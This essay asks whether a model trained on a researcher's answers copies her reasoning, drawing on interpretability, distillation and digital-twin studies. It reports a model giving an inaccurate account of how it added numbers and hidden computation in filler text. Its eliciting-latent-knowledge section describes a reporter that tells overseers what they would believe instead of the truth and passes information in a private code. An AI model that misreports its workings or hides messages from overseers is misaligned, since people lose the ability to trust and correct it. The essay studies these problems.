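Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add two numbers below 59 and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Clocks work the same way with twelve numbers, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Many of the networks learned to represent the numbers as points on a circle, and Zhong and colleagues described two methods that such networks used to find the answer.

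The Clock method adds the angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Together they make 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30, and 1 is at 30 degrees.

The Pizza method finds the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8, so the network can read the sum from the line the midpoint falls on. This fails for numbers opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is always the centre of the circle. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied made up for this by using several circles that spaced the numbers differently. It was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the complete network was always right.

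Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with different attention strengths and reported that those with stronger attention mostly learned Clock, while those with weaker attention mostly learned Pizza. Clock has to multiply values that come from the two inputs, which attention makes easy. Pizza needs only absolute values, which the other layers can readily compute. If this account is right, the same training data produced two algorithms with perfect answers, and attention strength largely determined which one a network learned.

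McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed this in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, arguing that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the correct answer is the one that appears in every set. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The networks do this approximately, using sets of numbers that are close together in a particular sense.

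In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded trained networks from the 2023 study and found that the supposed Clock network arranged its information in the same flat disc as the Pizza network. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave the same result. They concluded that the Clock method is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

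This rebuttal rests on many networks, including two of the original ones, so the 2023 study is no longer good evidence that training produces two algorithms for this task. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a network that receives the two numbers side by side instead of blending them at the start, and it arranged its information in the shape of a doughnut. They count the disc and the doughnut as one class of solution because flattening the doughnut can produce the disc, though someone interested in finer detail could reasonably call them different.

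Whether two systems use the same algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues compare this to two programs that explore a map outwards from the same starting point but store their lists of places differently. A copy might broadly share Hannah's procedure, in that it evaluates the source of the data before the size of the effect, but carry out each step in a way she would not recognise.

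### How a language model adds and diagnoses

Language models are much harder to examine than these small networks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They built a substitute for parts of the model from components that are easier to interpret, traced how these components affected one another, and then changed the corresponding activity in the real model to see whether its output changed as expected.

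When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5, much as people remember the addition table. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of that method inside the model. They explain that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, but learned to add as training adjusted its numbers, so nothing made its explanation match how it adds.

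The same component for "6 plus 9" is also active when nobody has asked for a sum, such as when the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the component with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the component to calculate the year, because replacing a mere by-product of the calculation would not change the answer.

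Another case is closer to Hannah's job. The model read about a woman in the thirtieth week of pregnancy with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The symptoms had activated a representation of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the text did not contain the word. Representations of gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active as alternatives. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the representation of pre-eclampsia, the model asked about loss of appetite instead, which fits the alternatives. In this case, at least, the model's steps resemble those of a doctor who considers several explanations and asks the question that would support the most likely one.

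In another medical case, the model asked a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath whether he had chest pain. His answer would help distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery, but Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had compared the two or had only associated heart problems with chest pain. They present all these cases as examples of what can happen inside the model. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured a small part of the mechanism. If Hannah's colleagues examined the copy's reply to the arithmetic plan, they might well learn very little.

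A single model may also combine several procedures. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it identifies Texas and then its capital, but it also uses a direct association between Dallas and Austin. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model that has learned to calculate may still answer simple problems from memory, as people do. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, found signs of real calculation in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. As the model added longer numbers, the form of the problem became readable in its early layers, followed by features of the calculation and then the digits of the sum. The answer became the model's first choice only near the last layer. This is weaker evidence than changing a layer and seeing the answer change, because information can be readable in a layer without the model using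 it.

A copy of Hannah could likewise recall her usual answer when a plan resembles those it has often seen, and work out an answer only when the plan is unusual. Hannah probably does this too, but not necessarily for the same plans.

### Training on recorded reasoning

Hannah's colleagues could try to transfer more of her procedure by asking her to write down her reasoning before each answer. For the arithmetic plan, she might write: "They don't say where the worked solutions come from. Collections like this often borrow from public tests. A rise of nine points is large for 10,000 examples. I suspect a leak." The training loss then covers her reasoning as well as her answer. A copy that never mentions where the data came from will have a higher loss, even if it reaches the right answer.

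This should produce a copy that writes the steps Hannah writes, but the copy's answer may not depend on those steps. The copy may settle on "leak" as soon as it reads the plan, and then write notes that lead to that answer because Hannah's notes always lead to hers.

Her colleagues can test this by editing the copy's notes. They let the copy write notes for 100 plans where it suspects a leak, then change a crucial line in each set to "The team wrote the test afterwards and kept it private". They also remove anything in the plan that contradicts the new line, and let the copy continue from there. Hannah would drop her suspicion if she believed that line. If the copy still answers "leak" for, say, 90 of the 100 plans, most of its answers don't depend on the line. If it changes nearly all of its answers, the line matters, though the copy may still use it differently from Hannah.

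Lindsey and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match what happens inside it. In their addition example, the model gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have influenced the sum. Reasoning written before an answer can influence it, but perhaps for reasons unrelated to its content. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of fairly easy competition math problems right when it had to answer immediately. With meaningless text such as "Filler: 1 2 3" between the problem and the answer, it got 51%. The filler contains no reasoning, so the model must have used the extra positions for hidden computation. Some of the benefit of written reasoning may also come from hidden computation.

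The copy's answer is more likely to depend on its written reasoning when that reasoning is long. A transformer can carry out only a limited number of steps before it produces the next word-piece, and the text it has written is its only way of passing a result from its last layer back to its first. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write intermediate results into the text. Redwood's finding that most progress since GPT-4 came from written reasoning also suggests that models use the text to solve hard problems. The notes are therefore least reliable as an account of the copy's procedure when a question is easy enough to answer without them. This is probably true of many of the questions Hannah answers in five minutes.

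Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect text to stay understandable when a model learned to produce it by imitating people. They think this is less likely if developers then reward the model heavily for solving problems, because the reward favours whatever text helps the model reach the solution. Training only on Hannah's notes avoids such rewards. But the copy might need more written steps than she does, or different ones, and training on her notes doesn't teach it to write them.

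Her notes also leave out some of her thinking. She writes that nine points is a large rise, but not how she judged that, which may depend on dozens of results she only half remembers. The copy has to fill this gap with its own computation. More detailed notes would leave smaller gaps, but they would take her longer to write, and having to write everything down could change how she thinks.

Instead of training a model on Hannah's explanations, one could train it to report on its own workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) does this and tests whether access to its own internals lets a model explain itself better than another model can explain it. An accurate report of how the copy reached an answer would often differ from what Hannah would say about how she reached hers, so training the copy to report accurately would make it a worse copy on such questions.

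### What equal answers are good for

If the arithmetic team only wants to know whether to search the worked solutions for test problems, a copy that always gives the same answers as Hannah is as useful as she is. Any argument in its reply is also as good as hers, even if the copy found it by a different route, because the team can check it against the plan.

The copy is a poor source of information about itself. It gives the same answer as Hannah to every question, including "How did you reach that answer?" She might truthfully reply that the plan reminded her of a study from last year and that she compared the scores. The copy would give the same reply without having compared anything. A psychologist who studied how the copy works would find one way of producing Hannah's answers, but not necessarily her way. To decide whether it is hers, he would need other evidence, such as how long she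 takes over different plans or what she looks at first.

Her colleagues also use what they know about how Hannah works to predict her mistakes. She reads plans from the top and gets tired, so they double-check her reviews of long plans, especially the last pages. A copy with exactly her question-to-answer function would make these mistakes just as often. But in practice her colleagues can compare only some of the answers, and her habits are a poor guide to where the copy goes wrong on the rest. The copy can also fail in ways that she can't. If an engineer rounds off its numbers so that it runs on a cheaper computer, the resulting errors will depend on the copy's procedure, just as a misprint in a table of sums has different effects from a skipped addition.

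Whether the copy understands experiments depends on what understanding is. If it is only the ability to answer every question well, including follow-up questions, the copy understands whatever Hannah understands. Block's machine is a counterexample to that definition if searching a list isn't understanding. If understanding also requires a certain kind of process, such as representing the possible causes and using them to reach a conclusion, finding out whether the copy understands requires looking for that process inside it. The pre-eclampsia experiment provides a little evidence about the process inside a model, but it covers only one prompt and one model.

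Matching Hannah's answers is even weaker evidence that the copy has experiences like hers. Some philosophers think experience depends on a system's algorithm, others think it depends on living tissue, and the copy could differ from Hannah in both. Asking the copy about its experiences doesn't help. If Hannah often writes "this plan worries me", the copy will write it just as often, because training raises the probability of those words whether or not anything in the copy resembles worry.

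## Where the copy and the researcher give different answers

In practice, a copy of Hannah will sometimes disagree with her. Her colleagues have 1,700 of her answers to train on, and an enormous number of functions fit them all. Suppose each plan has twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether the sample is small and whether there is a control group, and Hannah's verdict is also yes or no. There are then 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 kinds of plan. Even if every training answer covers a different kind, 1,046,876 kinds have no answer, and any combination of verdicts on those is consistent with the answers she gave. The data therefore don't determine which function is hers, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

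Copying can work because training favours simple patterns over arbitrary ones and the pretrained model has already learned which patterns are common in reviews of experiments. But two simple patterns can fit the same answers. Suppose 240 of the training plans rely on fewer than 20 measurements, and Hannah doubted all 240 because chance could have produced the result. A copy that has learned "small sample means doubtful" would agree with her on all 240.

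A team then wants to find out whether a language model saw a certain private document during training. The document contains a random 20-digit number, and the team will ask the model for that number three times. The chance of guessing it in three tries is 3 in 10²⁰, so even one correct answer could not plausibly be luck. Hannah would accept three attempts, but the copy rejects the plan for having too few. Training the copy for longer on the same 240 plans won't help, because its rule already gives the right verdict on all of them.

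### New questions and the average score

Hannah's colleagues need her most when a plan is unlike any they have seen, and those are the plans for which the copy has the fewest examples. They seldom need her for the thirtieth arithmetic plan, because by then they can guess her answer. Unfamiliar plans keep coming up in research, since a team has little reason to run an experiment if it already knows the result.

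An average score hides this problem. Suppose 90% of plans are of familiar kinds and 10% are new, and the copy agrees with Hannah on 95% of the familiar plans and 60% of the new ones. Its overall agreement is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

Out of 1,000 plans, the copy disagrees with Hannah on 45 familiar ones and 40 new ones, so the new plans account for almost half of the disagreements although they are only a tenth of the total. Average agreement can rise while the copy gets worse at new plans. If retraining raises agreement on familiar plans to 97% and lowers it on new ones to 45%, the average rises from 91.5% to 91.8%. If colleagues ask about fewer familiar plans, so that half of their questions are about new ones, the original copy agrees with Hannah only 77.5% of the time.

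As with the volunteer plans, a random test set may hold too few new plans to show this. If about 30 of 300 plans are new, a score of 60% on them has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should stop treating a retained average score as the default evidence that distillation worked, and should report the losses that matter for the intended use.

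### Models that pass the same test

Two models can fit the same data but make different predictions. In a simple model of an epidemic, for example, each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β per day and stays infectious for D days. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. The growth rate is 0.25 both when β = 0.5 and D = 4 and when β = 0.3 and D = 20. But at the peak, 15% of the population is infected at once in the first case and 53% in the second. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use this kind of model to show that the forecast can depend on the starting values of the fitting procedure.

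They then looked for the same effect in large neural networks by training 50 of them to name the object in a photograph. The networks had the same design and training data and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the examples. On new photographs from the usual collection, each network was right about 75.9% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but any two networks gave different answers on 16% of the photographs. On a second collection, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and places, two networks disagreed 51% of the time.

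Part of that increase comes from the choice of objects, since the test on the second collection used only the 113 kinds of object that appear in both collections. On the same kinds in the usual collection, two networks disagreed 24.5% of the time, so the unusual settings roughly doubled the disagreement. Disagreement was lower for a larger network that had first trained on hundreds of millions of other images, but it still rose from 9% to 25%. This comparison is more relevant because Hannah's copy also starts from a pretrained model.

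Language models behaved similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of one model to judge how alike two sentences are. All matched human judgements about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But some versions relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do. The correlation between each version's judgements and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and the ordinary test didn't reveal this difference. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) likewise points out that distillation can change a model's social biases without affecting the usual measures of performance.

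If the random seed decides which rule a network learns, Hannah's colleagues might train one copy that doubts every small sample and another that reasons about chance. Both might get the same test score. Other faults would appear in every copy. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. If Hannah highlights the doubtful passages of a plan before anyone stores it, every copy will learn to look for highlighting, which a fresh plan won't have.

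### Students that do not match their teachers

So far, the copy has matched Hannah on the training questions, but training may fail to achieve even that. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. They often gave both networks the same design, so some setting of the student's numbers would have copied the teacher perfectly. A small student network that read handwritten digits agreed with its teacher on over 99% of new images, but for larger networks that sorted photographs into 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80%, even with the largest training set they tried. In a related experiment, where the teacher combined five networks, agreement reached at most 86%.

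More data helped only a little, and it made it harder for the student to match the teacher on the training images. With 50,000 artificial images added, a student of the same design as its teacher agreed with it on only 95% of the images it was trained on. In a simpler set-up, making 5,000 passes through the training data instead of 300 raised agreement on that data from 79% to 83%. The student matched the teacher almost perfectly only when its starting values were a blend that included enough of the teacher's values. Stanton and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle is finding the right values, because the training procedure gets stuck on worse ones.

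Nobody can start a copy from a blend of Hannah's neurons. Her colleagues also have less information to train on than Stanton and colleagues had, because a teacher network gives a probability for every category, while Hannah gives one reply. But a pretrained language model's first outputs are much closer to an expert's reviews than a randomly initialized network's are to its teacher's outputs.

Two models can also agree often simply because both are usually right. If one is right on 75% of questions and another on 95%, they must agree on at least 70%, even if neither trained on the other's answers. To account for this, Stanton and colleagues also trained students on a different teacher, and these often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did. Hannah's colleagues could use the same control by training a second model on another reviewer's answers. If that model agrees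 with Hannah as often as her own copy does, the copy has mostly learned to review experiments competently and has learned little that is particular to her.

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports this picture. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again found that students never fully agreed with teachers of the same design, although on small datasets the students that agreed more also gained more from distillation. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) studied language models with up to 14 billion parameters and tested the students on 19 tasks. Distillation improved the smallest students by up to 10% on average. In mathematics, however, students that scored higher did not agree with their teachers significantly more often, and good students did not always follow their teachers' reasoning. The study measured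 similarity of reasoning by word overlap, so some of that difference may be only in phrasing.

Two other results are more encouraging. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a study of networks that classify particle collisions, distillation brought students closer to their teachers' probabilities in all 30 pairs, and on average more than halved the distance. Where a student trained alone would have done better than its teacher, distillation pulled it towards the teacher's mistakes. That is a drawback in physics but useful for making a copy of Hannah. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) finds that a language model trained on a teacher's written reasoning still largely follows the teacher's probabilities on unseen test questions. Students can evidently learn a good deal about a particular teacher, but you can't tell how much from a high score.

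### Copying the style first

A copy's replies can resemble Hannah's long before its judgements do. In early 2023, many developers fine-tuned small open models on the outputs of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained such imitations for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) and asked about 70 paid online workers to compare their outputs with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the imitations' outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

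Results were different on tests of knowledge, such as Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people have typed into a search engine. Gudibande and colleagues compared imitation training on a broad mixture of conversations with imitation training on 6,000 short factual questions and answers.

| Training on ChatGPT's outputs | Smaller model (7 billion numbers) | Larger model (13 billion numbers) |
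|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mixture of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Factual questions only | 22 | 27 |

*Scores of the imitations on Natural Questions, as reported by Gudibande and colleagues. ChatGPT scored 31.*

Broad imitation made both models worse at answering the questions, while their style kept getting closer to ChatGPT's. Before training, the model wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT wrote one. After training on the most data, it did so in 81%, close to the 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT. When asked about a technical method, the best imitation model followed ChatGPT's structure of an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its answer was completely wrong. Workers who didn't know the subject could easily miss the error.

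Gudibande and colleagues explain this by saying that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which knowledge to use and how to present it. If so, training a model on answers that depend on facts it lacks teaches it to guess confidently. They also found that a better base model helped much more than further imitation data. Base models have improved greatly since then, so a copy of Hannah today would probably get few textbook facts wrong. It could still get her judgement wrong, and a sensible review in her voice that names a different explanation than she would is harder to spot than nonsense.

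### When the copy knows more than Hannah

Pretraining can also give the copy information that Hannah lacks. Suppose the base model was trained on both the test and the website where the arithmetic team found its worked solutions, and some pattern of activity inside it reflects that the two share many problems. Hannah has five minutes and only the plan, so she would answer that practice is the most likely explanation. Should the copy give her answer or report the overlap?

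In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible action. A thief might steal the diamond and feed the camera a false picture. To predict that picture correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering, although a person watching the video sees only a safe diamond. The designers add a second component, the reporter, which has access to the system's internal workings and answers questions in ordinary language. They train the reporter on easy cases, where people can be confident of the right answer.

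Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. The direct translator puts what the system has inferred about the diamond into words. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. In easy cases, the person believes the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If the thief fools the camera, only the direct translator reports it.

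Any mistake in the training answers favours the simulator. Suppose Hannah missed a leak in 50 of her training plans. On each, the simulator gives her mistaken answer a probability of 90%, while the translator, which has detected the leak, gives it 10%. The simulator's total loss is then lower than the translator's by 50 × ln 9, or about 110 nats. To remove these 50 plans, her colleagues would need someone to find the leaks that Hannah missed.

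The simulator is the right result for anyone who wants a faithful copy, even where Hannah is wrong. But the arithmetic team needs to know about the leak. They could try asking the copy "What is true?" instead of "What would Hannah say?", but if Hannah supplied the training answers to both questions, she gave the same reply each time, so the copy can't learn from her answers to treat the questions differently.

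The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to train a direct translator. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but found a possible counterexample to each main family of ideas. One family would reward the reporter for giving different answers in two situations that look identical on camera. A simulator can earn that reward by using the system's internal state to choose randomly among the stories that fit the video. Another family would reward answers that help a second AI system with some task. The reporter could earn that reward by passing on useful information in a private code, for example through arbitrary answers to questions that no person can check. These counterexamples rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so they show that a method could fail but don't show that ordinary training would produce a simulator.

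*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that models often hold relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. It proposes labelling each training example with the quality of the oversight behind it, then prompting the trained model for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. Hannah's records similarly label each answer with the time and tools she had. A copy that has learned how her answers change between five minutes and five hours could be given a label such as "unlimited time, every source". But none of her answers has that label, so the records again don't determine how the copy will respond to it.

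### Asking about a wider range of plans

Hannah's colleagues could have caught the small-sample rule with paired plans, like the two versions of the arithmetic plan. In one pair, a team asks for the 20-digit number three times in one plan and 300 times in the other. In another pair, a team compares two teaching methods with three pupils or with 300. Hannah would change her verdict only in the teaching pair, while a copy with the crude rule would change it in both. Judging ten such pairs takes her five hours at fifteen minutes a plan, and her colleagues can use them for training or testing.

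However, someone has to suspect the rule before writing the pairs. With twenty features, 190 pairs of features might interact, and the copy may have learned something nobody thought to list. Making the questions strange for variety doesn't help either. When Stanton and colleagues added random noise or unrelated pictures to the training images, students agreed with their teachers less than students trained on ordinary images did. On Natural Questions, too, examples close to the intended use worked better than a large general mixture.

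### Leaving some questions to Hannah

A copy can also decline to answer when it is unsure. Networks that differ only in their random seed disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, so Hannah's colleagues could train five copies with different seeds and send her every plan on which the copies disagree. D'Amour and colleagues report that such groups of models detect unfamiliar inputs effectively.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the copies disagree on 70% of the new plans and 5% of the familiar ones. Of 1,000 plans, Hannah gets 70 new ones and 45 familiar ones, which take her just under 29 hours to review. If the copy still agrees with her at the same rate on each kind of plan, it matches her on 93.8% of the other 885. That is only a little better than 91.5%, but she now reviews most of the new plans herself. The danger is in the 30 new plans on which all five copies agree. If "small sample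 means doubtful" is the easiest rule to learn, all five may have learned it, and they will all reject the 20-digit test.

Comparing copies is more informative than reading one copy's probabilities. When a single copy gives "yes" a probability of 50%, Hannah may be inconsistent about such plans, or the copy may be unable to predict her answer. If all five copies give 50%, inconsistency is the more likely explanation. If some give 95% and others 5%, the copies are unable to predict her answer.

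*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) warns that distillation introduces distortions, so a student's uncertainty may differ from its teacher's. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains a student to predict how widely a language model's answers to a question will vary, then uses that prediction to flag answers that are probably false. Students that predicted the variation better also tended to be better at flagging, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across models and settings. Asking a language model the same question many times shows how much its answers vary, but this would work less well with Hannah, because she would remember the question and each repetition would take another fifteen minutes.

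### Asking Hannah again

Hannah's colleagues can add her replies to the 115 plans to the training set and retrain the copies every few months. This applies the idea behind DAgger to whole questions, since the new examples come from situations where the copies have trouble. It corrects only the trouble that someone notices, so she should also review some plans on which the copies agree. Reviewing a random 5% of those 885 plans takes her another 11 hours, and she can expect to see one or two of the 30 new ones.

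Asking Hannah again about familiar questions probably won't much improve the copy's answers to unfamiliar ones. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) tested models that read charts. Student models practised on one collection of charts, and a teacher model gave feedback on their own answers. On a different collection, a student that had practised on 300 questions was right 28.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, a difference small enough to be chance. The teacher was right 41.2% of the time. These figures measure accuracy, not agreement, but they suggest that feedback should cover the kinds of question that matter. Hannah can't give feedback in advance on a kind of plan that nobody has proposed yet.

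### Letting Hannah choose the rule

The remedies described so far give the copy more of Hannah's answers and leave it to find the pattern in them. Imitative generalisation, which Barnes developed with Christiano at OpenAI, would let Hannah judge the pattern. Barnes explains the method in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* using photographs of dogs. All the huskies in the training photographs stand on snow, so "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with white at the bottom" fit the photographs equally well. A network may learn either description, but a person who reads both will immediately prefer the first.

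For Hannah, the training data would be past experiments whose correct explanation is now known. A program searches for written notes, z, that make the following score as high as possible:

ln P(z) + Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P(z) is how plausible Hannah finds the notes before seeing the data. The second term adds up how well the notes, as she would apply them, predict the known explanation yᵢ of each experiment xᵢ. Suppose "distrust small samples" and "distrust results that chance could easily produce" explain the past experiments equally well, but she gives the first a plausibility of 1% and the second 20%. The second note then scores higher by ln 20, or about 3 nats. She can't rate millions of candidate notes herself, so two models learn to predict her ratings, and she keeps adding new ratings as the search continues.

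Hannah then uses the winning notes to review a sample of the new plans, and a model trains on her reviews. Because the sample comes from the plans the model will be used on, the model doesn't have to extrapolate from old patterns to a new kind of question. The notes can also contain knowledge that Hannah lacked. The trained model is meant to answer as she would if she had studied all the past experiments, so it would no longer be a copy of her as she is now. This might narrow the gap between what she would say and what a model has learned.

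Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching through long texts for the best one is hard, and the notes might be too long for anyone to read without amplification. Some knowledge, such as how to recognise a breed of dog or Hannah's sense that nine points is too large a rise, may be hard to put into words. Barnes suggests replacing some of the text with a neural network whose parts have labels, such as "detects pointed ears". But a part that detects snow could be labelled "detects huskies" and still fit every training photograph, so Hannah would have to understand the network well enough to notice the wrong label.

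## How closely models have reproduced particular people

Hannah's colleagues can get an idea of how good her copy might be from models that researchers have made of real people. One of those people was the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and most of the others were members of the public who answered long surveys.

### A model of a philosopher

For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and kept four of the model's answers to each without selecting for quality. Then 425 people tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

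The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer over the model's 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and 98 ordinary research participants did little better than guessing. On the simple assumption that the experts guessed whenever they didn't recognise Dennett's answer, they recognised it on a share k of the questions, where k + 0.2(1 − k) = 0.51, so k is about 0.39.

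That is impressive for a model several generations old, but testing whether people can tell answers apart doesn't measure whether the answers agree. Asked whether a robot could have beliefs, a model might answer "no" in lively prose full of Dennett's favourite comparisons. Dennett thought the answer was yes, but a reader who knew his style better than his views might still choose the model's answer. If a model stated his view exactly but in flat prose, readers would probably choose Dennett's own answer every time. The models that imitated ChatGPT also matched its style better than its content.

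The participants also couldn't question the model and only read finished answers. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge questions the machine and can follow up a suspicious reply. And Dennett had been publishing on philosophical questions for decades, so the model's training data included his views on many of them. Hannah's colleagues, by contrast, send her plans that nobody has written about before.

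### Copies of survey participants

Park, Zou and colleagues simulated 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played games for real money. They repeated all three tasks two weeks later.

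To make a copy, Park and colleagues put what they knew about a person into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would. They left out the person's answers to the questions they were testing. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the first version of the study, the copies reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), which sets out a research programme on copies of personalities, stresses that this 85% is relative to people's own consistency and is not the share of answers that matched.

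Toubia and colleagues collected a similar dataset and made it public. Over four sessions, 2,058 Americans spent an average of about two and a half hours answering questions on topics including their personality, knowledge and finances. The researchers held back 88 of the questions for testing, 48 from classic experiments on biased judgement and 40 on whether to buy a product at a given price. Participants answered these again in the last session. Social scientists call copies made from such data "digital twins", a term borrowed from engineering.

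The score for each answer is

1 − |copy's answer − person's answer| / range of possible answers

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) scores each copy by how close its answers are to the person's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the copy answers 6, the copy scores 1 − 1/6, or 83%. On a yes-or-no question, it scores either 100% or 0%. The copies averaged 71.7%, which is 87.7% of the score people got for matching their own earlier answers when asked again. The copies also reproduced about half of the behavioural effects in the experiments, such as people's tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as losses instead of gains.

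Whether 71.7% is good depends on how well anyone could have done and how well a model that knew nothing about the person would do.

### The person's own consistency

Test-retest agreement is how often a person gives the same answer when asked a question again later. In *Twin-2K-500*, participants' test-retest agreement was 81.72%. A copy that scored 95% would be matching slips and passing moods that the person would not repeat, so 81.72% is a more sensible target than 100%.

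It isn't a strict limit, though. In the invented table, Hannah's five-minute answers to the arithmetic plan have probabilities of 60% (for practice), 15% and 25%. The chance that two of her replies agree is

0.60² + 0.15² + 0.25² = 44.5%

A perfect copy draws its answers from the same probabilities as Hannah, so it also matches her replies 44.5% of the time. A model that always replies "practice" matches 60% of them, more than either Hannah or the perfect copy, though it contains less information about her. Test-retest agreement is therefore the score a perfect copy would get, and a crude rule can exceed it on questions the person answers inconsistently.

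Scoring the copy's probabilities instead of its single answer removes this advantage. Park and colleagues did this for 200 of their participants using the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Like the log loss, it is lowest on average when the copy's probabilities equal the person's.

The gap between the two sessions also matters. After a day, Hannah would remember what she wrote and repeat it, so her agreement with herself would be misleadingly high. After two years, it would be low partly because her opinions had changed. Two weeks is probably enough for people to forget their answers to a long multiple-choice survey, but Hannah might need a couple of months to forget a plan that she spent fifteen minutes criticising.

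### What a generic model would have scored

People resemble one another, so a model can predict a person's answers fairly well without knowing anything about her. Suppose a generic model, with no information about the individual, had scored an invented 65% on the questions in *Twin-2K-500*. Then the copies' 71.7% would have closed

(71.7 − 65) / (81.7 − 65) = 6.7 / 16.7 = 40%

of the gap between the generic model and the person's own consistency. "87.7% of test-retest agreement" sounds much better than "40% of the gap", but they describe the same copies.

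The current version of the study by Park and colleagues, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, gives figures for both ends of this gap. It covers 150 questions from the General Social Survey and counts an answer as correct only if the copy picks the same option as the person.

| Method | Answers matched | Share of test-retest agreement | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | Below the baseline |
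| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% (baseline) |
| Copy from age, sex, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Copy from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Copy from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Smaller model, fine-tuned on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

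*Matches reported by Park and colleagues; the last two columns are arithmetic.*

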